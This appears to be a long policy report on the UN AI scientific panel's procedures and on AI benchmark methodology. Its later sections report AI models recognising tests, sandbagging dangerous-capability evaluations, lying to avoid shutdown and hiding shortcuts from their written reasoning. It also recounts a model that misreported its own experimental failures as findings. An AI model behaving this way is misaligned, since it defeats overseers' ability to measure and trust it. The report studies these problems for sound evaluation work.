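The scientists kept the supplement short by covering only subjects where research had advanced, such as emissions scenarios and the cooling effect of sulphur pollution. They concluded that the new findings either confirmed the main conclusions of 1990 or gave no reason to change them. A short update was enough because negotiators could find everything else in the 1990 report. The UN Panel could work the same way after 2027, with one full baseline and then brief annual reports on what had changed. Governments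 approved the supplement too, so their involvement does not rule out an update within a year.

### Confidence language

The IPCC now requires its authors to express uncertainty in a fixed vocabulary. They rate the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement as low, medium or high. They then combine the two ratings into a level of confidence, from very low to very high.

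Both ratings are necessary because one can be high when the other is low. Five studies of the same small dataset may agree perfectly and still be limited evidence, while fifty careful studies may reach conflicting results. A government would do well to pay for new data in the first case, and to ask researchers why their results differ in the second.

When authors can put a probability on a finding, they choose from a set of defined terms. The main ones are:

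| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The likelihood bands overlap, so anything that is very likely is also likely. In the 2001 assessment, however, "likely" meant 66 to 90%, so readers comparing reports from different years have to check the definitions.

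In this vocabulary, the main prediction of 1990 might read, "If emissions follow the business-as-usual scenario, the world is likely to warm by 0.2 to 0.5°C a decade (medium confidence)." The reader would then know that the authors saw at least a two-in-three chance of warming within that range and considered the support for this judgement moderate. "Very likely" would have meant a chance of at least nine in ten. The rewritten sentence is only an illustration, since nobody knows which term the 1990 authors would have chosen. The opening condition matters as much as the probability, because emissions did not follow the scenario.

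### How the UN Panel writes its reports

No government approves the reports of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, and the Panel says the UN does not review or approve its findings either. The UN General Assembly did not write rules of procedure for the Panel or say who should. The climate panel and its biodiversity counterpart, the Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services (IPBES), each have a plenary of member states that decides such matters. Tony Oweke, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, says governments could not agree on detailed principles for the AI panel and settled for a vague resolution. The Panel's co-chairs and vice-chairs therefore have to write the rules.

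Bengio described the working method to the General Assembly in June 2026, in a briefing that the UN transcribed. Members chose their own working groups and could read the other groups' drafts and attend their meetings. After the Panel met in Madrid in April, volunteers from each group formed a small editorial team. At the end, each member could either sign off on the whole report or have a disagreement stated in it. No member could veto the majority view, and none chose to dissent.

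The steps Bengio described did not include review by outside experts. The British delegate asked whether the Panel would publish its methodology, and neither co-chair answered at the meeting.

Ressa told the same meeting that 40 scientists who have to agree will "build toward the center", and called the report "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". A text can evidently lose its sharper claims even when governments aren't involved. Readers can't tell what the Panel left out. Some members may have been more worried than the report suggests, and others less. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), researchers at Umeå University in Sweden, criticised the Panel in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* for smoothing over its disagreements. They asked it to use calibrated confidence language and to explain how it chose and ranked its topics.

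Thematic briefs get less scientific scrutiny than the annual report, according to Oweke. The Panel released its first one, on the break-in at Hugging Face, as an "advance unedited version" in the same summer as the incident. The IPCC's three rounds of review take at least 22 weeks in total (6 + 8 + 8), longer than the time between the incident and the brief.

The IPCC has its own lighter format, the technical paper, which governments do not approve. But technical papers may contain only material from the IPCC's full reports, which has already been reviewed. The UN Panel used its brief to assess a new event, on which there can have been little reviewed research. Governments got an assessment while the incident was still recent, but with a higher risk of error.

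Other scientific bodies fall between the IPCC and the UN Panel. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) compares several of them, including the UN's committee on atomic radiation (UNSCEAR). The table adds the UN Panel, which did not exist when the paper was published.

| Body | What governments do with the text | Who settles the final wording |
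|---|---|---|
| IPCC | Agree the outline, comment on drafts, approve the summary line by line | Governments, within limits set by the authors |
| IPBES | Agree the scope and approve the summary, usually in less detail | Governments |
| UNSCEAR | Supply data, request reports and review drafts | The committee's scientists |
| International AI Safety Report (2024 interim version) | Comment through nominated experts, who may record dissent | The chair |
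| UN Panel | Nothing | The 40 members |

The Irish representative used the right to dissent from the interim Safety Report, objecting that its tone was "excessively negative". The objection did not delay publication or change the wording, and readers could see that one country disagreed.

### Whether governments should approve the text

The UN Panel's independence from governments was contentious from the start. In the negotiations, developing countries wanted a limited way for governments to guide the Panel's administration, and more influence over the choice of experts. Oweke, who negotiated for them, reports that the global North "fervently opposed" any government influence. The North got most of what it wanted. Governments vote on the members and can question the co-chairs, but have no formal say over the text.

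The argument for involving governments is that officials are more likely to act on findings they helped produce. A minister can't easily dismiss a summary after their delegation has agreed to every sentence of it. Hughes and colleagues conclude that those who must act on an assessment should help make it, and that taking part also builds expertise in poorer countries.

Approval can also correct an imbalance among the authors. Hughes found that 14 countries supplied 60% of the authors who drafted the summaries for the IPCC's two most recent full assessments. The United States, Germany and the United Kingdom alone supplied 34%. Developing countries use the approval sessions to challenge how these authors frame the subject, and in the fifth assessment they fought hardest over how Working Group III sorted countries into categories. The UN Panel needs this correction less, because no country may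 have more than two of its 40 members.

IPCC findings have reached negotiators. At the 2007 climate talks in Bali, governments discussed an IPCC table that divided emission cuts between rich and poor countries, but eventually rejected the approach. The IPCC's special report on 1.5°C of warming, which governments had requested through the climate treaty, helped turn that figure from a political aim into a target that scientists studied closely.

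But neither case proves that line-by-line approval was the reason. Governments also approve IPBES summaries, yet a 2019 review suggested that IPBES needed to do more to feed its work into policy. The Stern Review of 2006, a study of the economics of climate change commissioned by the British government, had wide influence without international approval. The IPCC also has a close link to negotiations over a treaty that its members want to shape, which IPBES and the UN Panel may find hard to copy. The UN Panel reports to a dialogue at which governments exchange views.

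The main argument against involving governments is that they will weaken findings they dislike. Pouget and colleagues report that critics have accused the IPCC of being too optimistic about the effects of climate change for the sake of compromise. They think the danger is greatest when authors assign likelihoods to future scenarios. The 1990 summary is a partial counterexample, since governments approved a prediction of warming that turned out too high. Hughes's account of deleted and blurred sentences is stronger evidence that governments do weaken findings. The changes mostly affect the summary, which a careful reader can compare with the chapters, but few people outside the field read the chapters. Measurements should suffer less than predictions or policy options, because delegates can't easily bargain over the amount of carbon dioxide in a sample of air.

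Delay is the other common objection. The IPCC's *Decisions adopted by the Panel* include a timetable for a special report on cities that shows how much time governments add. The authors first met on 10 March 2025, and governments are due to approve the summary by 19 March 2027, about 106 weeks later. The final government review and the approval session take up the last 14 of those weeks, or 13%. The authors and reviewers need most of the remaining time to write two drafts and deal with the comments. An AI panel that dropped government approval but kept the rest of the IPCC's procedure would still need well over a year for each report. The UN Panel wrote its preliminary report in about six weeks mainly because it also skipped most of the review.

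#### The proposal for two reports

Some early plans for an AI panel kept governments out entirely. *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)* (Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2023) called for an expert-led body, free of political interference, that would deal only with safety and security. The body would also protect companies' intellectual property so that developers would share detailed information. Its authors included Mustafa Suleyman and Dario Amodei, who ran AI companies at the time, and Eric Schmidt, who had run Google. They had a good idea from experience of what companies might disclose, but their firms also stood to benefit from a body with no regulatory power.

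Pouget and colleagues argued a year later that no single body could be fast, rigorous and politically accepted at once. Their paper came out of a workshop that the Carnegie Endowment and the Oxford Martin School's AI Governance Initiative held in July 2024. They proposed two separate processes:

- The UN would run a broad assessment on the IPCC model, with governments closely involved and a cycle of several years. It would cover benefits as well as risks.
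- Independent scientists, based at another organisation, would report at least once a year on the risks of advanced AI. Governments might endorse the list of questions but would not edit the answers.

The two bodies would share some experts and hold joint events, and the UN could formally request the annual report as material for its own report. Neither body would have to wait for the other. Pouget and colleagues warned against a UN process led only by scientists. They thought it might dilute the discussion of risks and still fail to win the political support that comes from involving governments.

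The General Assembly chose roughly the model they had warned against. The world now has two assessments, but independent experts control both, and neither needs government approval. Nobody produces the slower report that governments would have negotiated. It is too early to say whether the warning was right, because the UN Panel has not yet published a comprehensive report.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) later recommended that each working group publish a report and then update it after six months, so that the UN Panel could keep up with the technology. The annual report could start from those findings. Working groups could also issue special reports on urgent subjects, and the thematic briefs now fill much the same role.

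Governments still try to influence the content. At the June briefing, China asked for practical recommendations on AI development, India urged the Panel to give opportunities as much attention as risks, and the European Union suggested nine topics for briefs. The co-chairs could decline any of these requests. At the IPCC, governments would have settled such matters when they agreed on the outline.

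### Disputes over independence

Four of the Panel's 40 members have their main jobs at large American technology companies, according to Oweke, who doubts whether the Panel can protect its experts from the industry's influence. These four can't outvote the other 36, but they could have more influence in a working group. If each member joined one of the seven groups, the average group had fewer than six people, and one company employee could have been about a sixth of the team writing about that company's business. But much of the best information about advanced models is inside these companies, and a panel without anyone from the industry might misread the evidence it gets.

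Professional and personal interests could also affect the Panel's judgement, and the UN General Assembly requires members to disclose them along with financial interests. The United Nations' *Panel Members* page lists Bengio, for example, as co-president of LawZero, a non-profit that works on safer AI. Tucker and colleagues observed that the preliminary report's emphasis on catastrophic risk matches the research interests of some of the Panel's best-known members. They did not question anyone's integrity, and people who study a risk may emphasise it because they understand it best. Without an account of how the Panel ranked its topics, outsiders can't tell whether the emphasis comes from members' expertise or from their interests.

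Inquirer Plus reported that the United States objected to the "nontransparent way" in which the UN chose the Panel's members. Guterres said that three UN bodies had reviewed the candidates: the International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO and the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies.

The last of these offices also coordinates the Panel's secretariat. According to Oweke, member states had not wanted the office to do this and had tried to spread the job across the UN agencies that work on AI. The UN says the secretariat supports the Panel when asked and does not direct the scientific work. Tucker and colleagues still want a firm separation, because the office has its own policies to promote.

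The dispute over money is more serious. The resolution encourages voluntary donations and says they should be made public. The Panel's named donors are the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund, part of eBay founder Pierre Omidyar's philanthropic group. Tucker and colleagues pointed out that the Panel had not published the amounts, the conditions or its members' declarations of interest. Without the amounts, outsiders cannot tell how much of the work each donor pays for. The article appeared in Tech Policy Press, which has also received Omidyar money, and its co-author Virginia Dignum sat on the UN advisory body that proposed the Panel.

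In September 2026, four days after the Panel released its first brief, Byline Times published an investigation into these donors, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest*. Ahmed (2026) reported close ties between the Panel and donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading AI developers, and wrote that the UN had responded by acknowledging "conflicts" of interest. At least one financial link was already public. The Omidyar Network announced in 2024 that it had bought shares in Anthropic, according to a Guardian disclosure quoted by the conservative American website BizPac Review in *The Guardian’s funding relationship with liberal group Omidyar raises conflict of interest* (2026).

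A conflict of interest is a reason to check a finding, but does not by itself make the finding wrong. The Panel's first brief strongly criticised safeguards at OpenAI, and a shareholder in Anthropic could gain from criticism of a competitor. But the Panel also criticised how developers in general train AI agents, which would apply to Anthropic too. Nothing in the public record shows that a donor changed a sentence.

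In June, the European Union asked how the Panel managed conflicts of interest. Ressa replied that, besides collecting disclosures, the Panel limits access to its meetings and documents, and members raise any concern about undue influence among themselves. Ressa did not mention publishing the disclosures, or any rule on when a member must withdraw from a discussion.

The IPCC took much longer to deal with the problem, working for 23 years without a formal conflict-of-interest policy. It adopted one in 2011, after the InterAcademy Council, a body representing national science academies, reviewed its procedures. The IPCC had asked for that review after critics found mistakes in its 2007 assessment, including a claim that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035, which had passed both expert and government review. At a meeting in Kampala in November 2011, the IPCC (2011) also made decisions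 about how it selects participants, reviews drafts and runs approval sessions.

The IPCC still keeps its authors' declarations of interests confidential and has a standing committee examine them, whereas the European Medicines Agency publishes its experts' declarations in a searchable database. The UN Panel began with stricter disclosure rules than the early IPCC had, but it does not let outsiders check its work as the IPCC does today. The Panel could publish the drafts, comments and replies behind its 2027 report without giving any government, company or donor a say in the text.

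## Tests of AI models: what scores can and cannot record

A model's benchmark score depends on the prompt, the tools, the computing budget, the number of attempts and the marking. Anyone using the score as a baseline has to know how the testers set all of these.

### How testers produce a score

Testers choose tasks to represent the ability they want to measure. GSM8K, for example, uses school mathematics problems to measure reasoning in several steps. The testers write a prompt, the instructions the model receives with each task. They decide which tools the model may use, such as web search or a program that runs code, and how many attempts it gets. They also limit how much computing it can use, usually by capping time or tokens, the fragments of words that models read and write. Finally, they mark the answers. A program can check a GSM8K answer by comparing two numbers, but longer work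 needs a human marker or a second AI model.

Suppose a test has 100 programming tasks. With ten minutes for each task and no way to run its code, a model completes 40. When the testers let it run the code and read the error messages, it completes 55. With an hour for each task, it completes 65. It has also done half the work on 20 of the remaining tasks, so a marker who gives partial credit adds 10 points and reports 75%. All four scores are correct for the time limit, tools and marking rules used.

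Testers can also set a budget too low. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) describe how Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, asked OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra to run a small experiment on other models. Astra set the token limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented the failures as a discovery about the models' abilities. If such failures occur at random, a model that can answer 70% of the questions will score about 55% (0.78 × 70%).

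Success rates depend on the pass mark. Fortune (2026) reported on an MIT study that graded AI's work from 1 to 9. In late 2025, models reached 7, or "minimally sufficient", on roughly 65% of tasks. When the researchers required a 9, the success rate never exceeded 50%, however much time the models had.

### The Panel's three benchmarks

Besides Humanity's Last Exam and FrontierMath, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reported results for GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions. Top scores on it rose from 36% in 2023 to around 95%.

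Scores on GPQA Diamond have little room left to improve. The best models miss about ten of its 198 questions, and the 95% margin of error on such a score is about 3 points either way. The top score on Humanity's Last Exam was only 45%, but it had risen by an average of 2.3 points a month. Even if it rises no faster, it will pass 90% around the start of 2028.

FrontierMath scores are comparable over time only if they cover the same tiers of problems. The Panel's chart is labelled as covering Tiers 1 to 3, which leaves out Tier 4, the hardest problems. A few months later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement gave a score of 98% on Tier 4, or 97.6% before rounding, according to the newsletter Latent Space. Plotting the Panel's latest figure of 88% and OpenAI's 98% on one line would combine two different tests and understate the progress, because Tier 4 is harder.

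OpenAI also reported 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles. MindStudio, a company that sells software for building AI agents, objected to OpenAI's chart comparing the result with those of older models. Astra had used an adapter that preserved its reasoning from one step to the next, while the older models had worked under less favourable conditions. MindStudio accepted that the adapter may be fair, since OpenAI's products may work the same way. But the chart does not show how much of the rise came from the model and how much from the adapter.

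OpenAI gave more useful detail about OSWorld 2.0, a test of how well a model operates a computer. It reported that Astra scored 72.6% with about 40 minutes for each task, while its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% with about 75 minutes. Astra scored higher in less time, so extra time cannot explain the gain.

### Tests built from paid work

The Remote Labor Index consists of 240 real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video and data analysis. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, human evaluators compare each piece of AI work with what a paid professional delivered for the same project. The automation rate is the share of projects where they judge the AI's work at least as good as the professional's.

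The best agent scored 2.5% when the index came out in October 2025. By the middle of 2026, the best score was still below 5%, according to one of the project's researchers in HRD's *Your AI agent isn’t as capable as you think, research finds*. The Center for AI Safety then tested newer models, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 15.8%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

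The rise is too large to be explained by chance. With 240 projects, the 95% margin is about 2 points either way for the first score and 6 points for the latest. It is harder to tell how much of the rise came from the models themselves. The Center for AI Safety paired the newer models with stronger scaffolding, the software that gives a model its tools and organises its steps, and Anthropic ran Fable 5.2 at a high effort setting. Someone would have to run a 2025 model with the 2026 scaffolding to separate these causes. The distinction matters to a forecaster who wants to know how fast the models are improving, but it may not matter to an employer, who would buy the model and the scaffolding together.

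Epoch AI tested six models on 11 tasks from its own staff's work, in areas such as graphic design, short research reports and planning experiments (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Each model got a workspace, a Google account and about as much background as a new employee would. It had one attempt at each task and no human help. Epoch then marked the results against the standards it sets for its employees.

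In October, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 led with an average of 65%. Hong and colleagues stress that this is still a failure, because an employee would have to find and correct the faults in every piece of work. They also warn that the models may have met the easier requirements first, so 65% does not mean that AI is 65% of the way to doing the job. Stricter marking would give a much lower score. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks* covers one such test, which has 1,490 assignments and gives no partial credit, so a single missing file fails the assignment.

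Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tied on Epoch's index, which combines many benchmarks. The models tended to reuse existing ideas and stick with their first attempt, and they preferred their own work to better work by people.

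GPT-6.2 Astra came first on GDPx, a set of 206 professional tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, law and biology. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) chose fields in which they expect the most advanced models to matter most, so they left out government and real estate. They also found that GPT-6.2 Astra was weak at software engineering. Its predecessor had a similar profile, according to Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*.

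These rankings can all be right, because the tests cover different work. A baseline should therefore record the score for each field, not only the name of the best model. Epoch's averages also come from a few tasks with one attempt each, so they can't establish small differences between models.

Epoch has removed one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try. This makes sense for a group that wants to know what AI still can't do, but it lowers the average score. If eleven tasks average 65% and a twelfth scores 100%, removing the twelfth lowers the average from 68% to 65%. A tester who drops each task once a model has mastered it could report 65% every year while AI took over more of the work.

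### Saturation

A benchmark is saturated when top models score so high on it that it no longer tells them apart. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, examined 60 widely used text benchmarks and rated 29 of them as highly or very highly saturated. They compared the best model's score, *s*₁, with the fifth-best, *s*₅:

*R* = (*s*₁ − *s*₅) / standard error of the difference

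saturation = exp(−*R*²)

The result is close to 1 when the gap between the models is small compared with what chance could produce, and close to 0 when the gap is large. Akhtar and colleagues count 0.7 or more as high and 0.9 or more as very high.

Suppose the best model scores 95% on 400 questions and the fifth-best scores 93%. The usual standard error is √[(0.95 × 0.05 + 0.93 × 0.07) / 400], or 1.7 percentage points. That makes *R* about 1.2 and the saturation 0.24, which is low. But Akhtar and colleagues replaced the number of questions with its square root, here 20, so that a few very large benchmarks would not distort the comparison. This raises the standard error to 7.5 points and the saturation to 0.93, which is very high.

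The count of 29 depends heavily on this choice. When Akhtar and colleagues used the full number of questions instead, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same band on their five-band scale. The order from least to most saturated hardly changed, so the study is better evidence about which benchmarks are saturated than about how many. The formula also gives a high value when five models all score 20%, even though the test is then too hard for them rather than too easy.

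Of the benchmarks less than two years old, 43% were saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old, a difference that chance could explain. The 43% figure matters more to the UN Panel, because it suggests that a benchmark published in 2027 could be useless for comparing the best models by 2029. Larger benchmarks were less saturated, though partly because the saturation formula depends on the number of questions.

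In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report the same difficulty at METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models. They found the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure as they improve.

Adjustable difficulty can keep a test useful as models improve. Mantell and Stewart report that on the strategy video game Slay the Spire, GPT-6 Astra won 98% of its runs at the base setting and 17% at the hardest, where top human players win an estimated 85%. The base setting can no longer separate the leading models, but the same game still can at its hardest setting.

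If a test covers a clearly defined task well, saturation (a score near 100%) means that models can do the task, and an assessment should record that. But readers can mistake a flat line at 95% for a sign that AI in general has stopped improving.

### Memorised answers

A model may score well on a benchmark because its training data included the answers. Developers may include them by accident, because they train models on large parts of the internet, where the questions and solutions of many benchmarks are freely available. The model may then fail on similar questions that were not in its training data.

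Akhtar and colleagues report that OpenAI concluded that scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test in which models fix bugs in real software, increasingly reflected how much of the relevant code the models had been trained on. OpenAI also found that some of the automatic checks rejected fixes that worked, so some errors raised scores and others lowered them.

Testers can check whether a model is relying on memory by giving it new tasks of the same kind. Slay the Spire is almost a decade old, and models know a lot about it, so Epoch tried a sequel that came out in 2026. At the sequel's hardest setting, Astra won 35% of its runs, compared with an estimated 95% for top human players. It therefore won more than a third as often as the best people in the new game, but only about a fifth as often in the old one (17% compared with 85%). If its success came mainly from memory, one would expect it to do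 worse relative to people in the new game.

Many testers now keep their questions private. This stops a model from memorising the answers, but cannot stop the test from becoming too easy as models improve. Akhtar and colleagues found private benchmarks no less saturated than public ones, but only four of the 60 benchmarks they studied were private, too few to be conclusive.

### What a test leaves out

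A score on a test of "reasoning" is useful only if the test measures reasoning. Psychologists call this property construct validity. For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks from leading conferences. About 78% of the benchmarks came with a definition of what they measured, but about half of those definitions were contested, so only about 41% (0.78 × 0.52) had a definition that was both stated and widely accepted. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, and only 16% came with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests.

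Some benchmarks reuse exam questions, and a mathematics exam that bans calculators uses numbers that are easy to work with by hand. Bean and colleagues point out that a model that does well on such an exam may still fail when the numbers are large, so the score is weak evidence of how well it calculates in general. Format requirements can also make a score too low. About a fifth of the benchmarks required answers in a set format, and a model that solves the problem but gets the format wrong may receive no credit.

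Benchmarks also cover few languages. People speak more than 7,000 languages, and the UN Panel cites an estimate that over 1,000 now have enough data and digital support for a meaningful place in AI. Of the 60 benchmarks that Akhtar and colleagues studied, 44 were in English only. This matters for safety because models give unsafe answers more readily in languages with little training data than in English. An English test of whether a model refuses to help with bank fraud would not cover an East African scam that uses mobile money and a local language.

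An average across languages can hide a gap between them. If a model scores 86% in nine languages and 26% in a tenth, its average is 80%. Speakers of the tenth language would learn nothing useful from that figure, and the average could later rise to 82% without any improvement in their language.

### Models that recognise a test

People often behave better when an inspector is watching. Something similar can happen with AI models, which complicates any test of behaviour.

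In *EvalDetectBench* (2026), researchers showed 12 models records of tests and of real use, and asked how likely each record was to be a test. A model's score was the probability that it would rate a randomly chosen test as more likely to be a test than a randomly chosen real case, so guessing would score 0.5. The four open-source models scored between 0.78 and 0.81, and the leading closed models also scored well above chance. But the researchers had told the models to look for tests, and a model working on a task may not consider whether it is being tested.

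Developers usually count how often a model writes, unprompted, that it may be in a test. Anthropic found such remarks in roughly 9% of the records from one evaluation of Claude Opus 4.7, according to *The Evaluation Differential* (2026). The true rate could be higher, because a model can recognise a test without writing that it has. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) examines this unstated recognition. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes a case in which an outside evaluator refused to give a verdict on a leading model's alignment, meaning whether it acts as its developers intend. The evaluator considered the results unreliable because the model had often said that it was in a test.

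Evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* summarises experiments in which researchers added thoughts about testing to a model's written reasoning, or removed them. Schoen and colleagues (2025) found that these edits changed how often models acted covertly. Knecht and colleagues (2026) found at most small effects on open-weight models' answers.

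If models behave differently when they recognise a test, the results can show a false trend. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of the situations it takes to be real and 2% of those it takes to be tests. If it recognises a fifth of the tests in 2027, testers record misbehaviour in 8.4% of cases (0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 2). If its successor behaves in the same way but recognises four-fifths of the tests in 2030, they record 3.6%. The measured rate falls by more than half even though the successor is no safer for users.

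#### Deception and deliberate underperformance

The UN Panel also reports laboratory experiments in which AI systems lied, cheated and broke their safety instructions to avoid a shutdown. It warns that a model that can deceive and can recognise a test could lower its own score on a test of dangerous abilities, whether or not a person told it to. The experiments show that models can deceive in situations researchers designed to elicit deception. They do not show how often leading models hide their abilities in ordinary testing, and the Panel gives no figure for that.

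Crude underperformance is easy to spot. On 100 questions with four options each, a model that guesses at random will get about 25 right, with a 95% margin of about 8 either way. A score of 10 would be strong evidence that the model can identify many of the correct answers and is avoiding them. But if a model aimed for 25, its score would look the same as random guessing.

Google reported in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) that its Gemini 4 Argon model did not sabotage safety monitoring, even in tests meant to tempt it, though on rare occasions during training it tried to game its grading. The sabotage result is somewhat reassuring, but a model that recognised the tests would also have passed them.

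#### When training spoils a measure

Many developers and evaluators read a model's written reasoning to see how it reached an answer. This works only while the reasoning reflects what the model does. Google described a training run in which a penalty meant to discourage shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The model discussed shortcuts less often, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them more than tripled. Anyone counting shortcuts from the reasoning would have recorded an improvement in honesty that had not happened.

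Training may have had a similar effect on tests of covert behaviour. *The Evaluation Differential* discusses work by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, in which training reduced covert actions but also made the models more aware of their situation. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from models recognising that they were being tested. Developers can reduce this problem by keeping some measures out of training and disclosing which ones they have trained on.

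### Keeping scores comparable

Regularly replacing a test's questions helps guard against saturation and memorised answers. The UN Panel favours tests that change over time and require a model to carry out a task in a working environment, though it notes that these cost more than question-and-answer tests and that few organisations have invested enough in them. Changing the questions also means that new scores can't be compared directly with earlier ones. A baseline therefore needs some questions that stay the same and are kept secret, and a way to connect old tests with new ones.

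Archived models can connect scores on an old test to scores on its replacement. Suppose the best model of 2027 scores 90% on an old test and 50% on its harder replacement, and the best model of 2028 scores 60% on the replacement. The best score on the replacement has risen by 10 points. Without the 2027 model's second score, readers would see a fall from 90% to 60%. Anyone can archive an open-weight model, and on Epoch's cybersecurity index, the best open-weight model in October 2026 was only about six or seven months behind the best closed models. Only the developer can archive a closed model, and an assessment would need the developer's permission to use it.

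An institute can also use an archived model to check its own testing. If it runs the same open-weight model every year with the same settings and the score changes by more than chance would explain, something in the test has changed.

National AI institutes can check one another in a similar way. The American, British and Singaporean institutes led a first joint exercise in November 2024, testing Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1. If two institutes follow the same written method and get different scores, the method omits a detail that affects the result. Joint testing would also improve language coverage, because each institute could write tasks in its own country's languages instead of translating English ones.

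Results from independent institutes would also reduce dependence on developers. Companies largely design the safety tests for their own models, and the UN Panel contrasts this with medicines and aircraft, which outsiders assess. The 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index and the 98% on FrontierMath were both announced by the company that makes the model. These results may be accurate, but a company can choose which ones to announce. Some methods also need access that outsiders lack. Researchers can train a classifier to judge from a model's internal activity whether it is being honest, but an outside evaluator can use one on a closed model only if the developer gives access to that activity.

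Finally, testers should examine the system that people use. OpenAI compared GPT-6 Astra with rival models on computer tasks chosen to provoke misbehaviour. To make the comparison fair, it ran them all with the same generic software and without the extra protections in its own products. Astra did even better with those protections on. A baseline needs both results, clearly labelled. The result without the protections is the right one for comparing models, and it indicates what might happen if somebody got round them. The product's result is closer to what users will experience.

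### What to write down for 2030

Documentation is often poor today. Of eight benchmarks that Epoch had recently looked at in October 2026, it verified one, found three flawed and could not judge the other four for lack of information. A tester who wanted to repeat a 2027 score in 2030 would need the following:

| Item | What to record |
|---|---|
| Ability | Its definition, and what the test leaves out |
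| Tasks | Every question and answer, including retired ones, with its language and source |
| Model | The exact version, the test date and who holds a copy |
| Surrounding system | The full prompt, tools, scaffolding and safeguards |
| Budget | Attempts, time, tokens and effort setting |
| Marking | The pass mark, any partial credit, and who or what marked the answers |
| Result | Scores for each task and language, the number of runs and the margin of error |
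| Exposure | Whether the tasks were public, whether the developer trained on the measure, and how often the model mentioned a test |
| Interests | Who ran the test, who paid, and who could withhold the result |

If an AI model marked the test, the testers must archive that model too, because a later version may mark more strictly or more leniently.

The testers should also keep the model's raw answers. Climate scientists could correct old sea temperatures because somebody had kept the readings, and AI testers could correct old marks in the same way. If the standard for "minimally sufficient" work changes by 2030, a new team could mark the 2027 answers again under the new standard, even if the developer had withdrawn the model. The team could not learn from those answers what the model would have done with more time or better tools, so the first testers should run the most important tests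 at several budgets while the model is still available.

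## Capability scales and trend lines

A benchmark that saturates within two or three years cannot show how AI changed over ten. Researchers have two main ways to build a longer record. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR measures models by the length of the tasks they can complete, based on how long those tasks take people. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI put both measures on one chart in its preliminary report as evidence that progress may be accelerating.

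### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI builds the index from the results of 41 benchmarks. It borrowed the method from educational testing, where examiners often have to compare students who sat different exams. Each AI model has a capability, *C*, and each benchmark has a difficulty, *D*, on the same scale. The expected score depends on the gap between them:

expected score = 1 / (1 + exp[−*a*(*C* − *D*)])

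A model should score 50% on a benchmark whose difficulty equals the model's capability, more on an easier one and less on a harder one. The slope *a* sets how quickly the score rises with capability, and it differs between benchmarks. A steeper slope makes a benchmark saturate sooner and narrows the range of capability over which it can separate models. Epoch AI can't observe capability, difficulty or slope directly, so it looks for the values that best fit all the recorded scores at once.

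This method can link tests that no longer overlap. Suppose the slope is 0.1 for every test. A 2022 model scores 50% on an old test, so its capability equals the test's difficulty, and analysts set both at 100. A 2024 model scores 88% on the same test, which puts it 20 points higher, at 120. It also takes a harder test and scores 27%, so the harder test must be 10 points above that model, at 130. A 2026 model takes only the harder test and scores 82%, which puts it at 145. The 2026 model is 45 points ahead of the 2022 model, even though the two never took the same test. The old test alone would have hidden more than half of that gain, because the 2026 model would score about 99% on it.

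The comparison depends on the 2024 model, the one tested on both benchmarks. If memorised answers had raised its score on the old test to 95%, the ratings of the harder test and the 2026 model would both be about 9 points too high. Epoch AI uses many models to link its benchmarks, so one bad score distorts the results much less. It still lists a way to run benchmarks under the same conditions among its method's requirements.

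The points have no natural unit. Epoch AI fixed the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a value of 130 and GPT-5 a value of 150, and any other two numbers would have fitted the data equally well. A model at 150 is therefore not 15% more capable than a model at 130. Within one benchmark, however, equal gaps multiply the odds of success by the same factor. In the example above, 10 points multiply the odds by about 2.7, which raises a score from 50% to 73%, or from 90% to 96%. A user may care much more about one of those gains.

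Epoch AI calls an index value on its own "an abstract number" and publishes curves that convert it back into expected scores on particular benchmarks. A single value also doesn't show what each model is good at, so two models could roughly tie on the index and still differ widely on the office tasks that Hong describes.

### METR's time horizon

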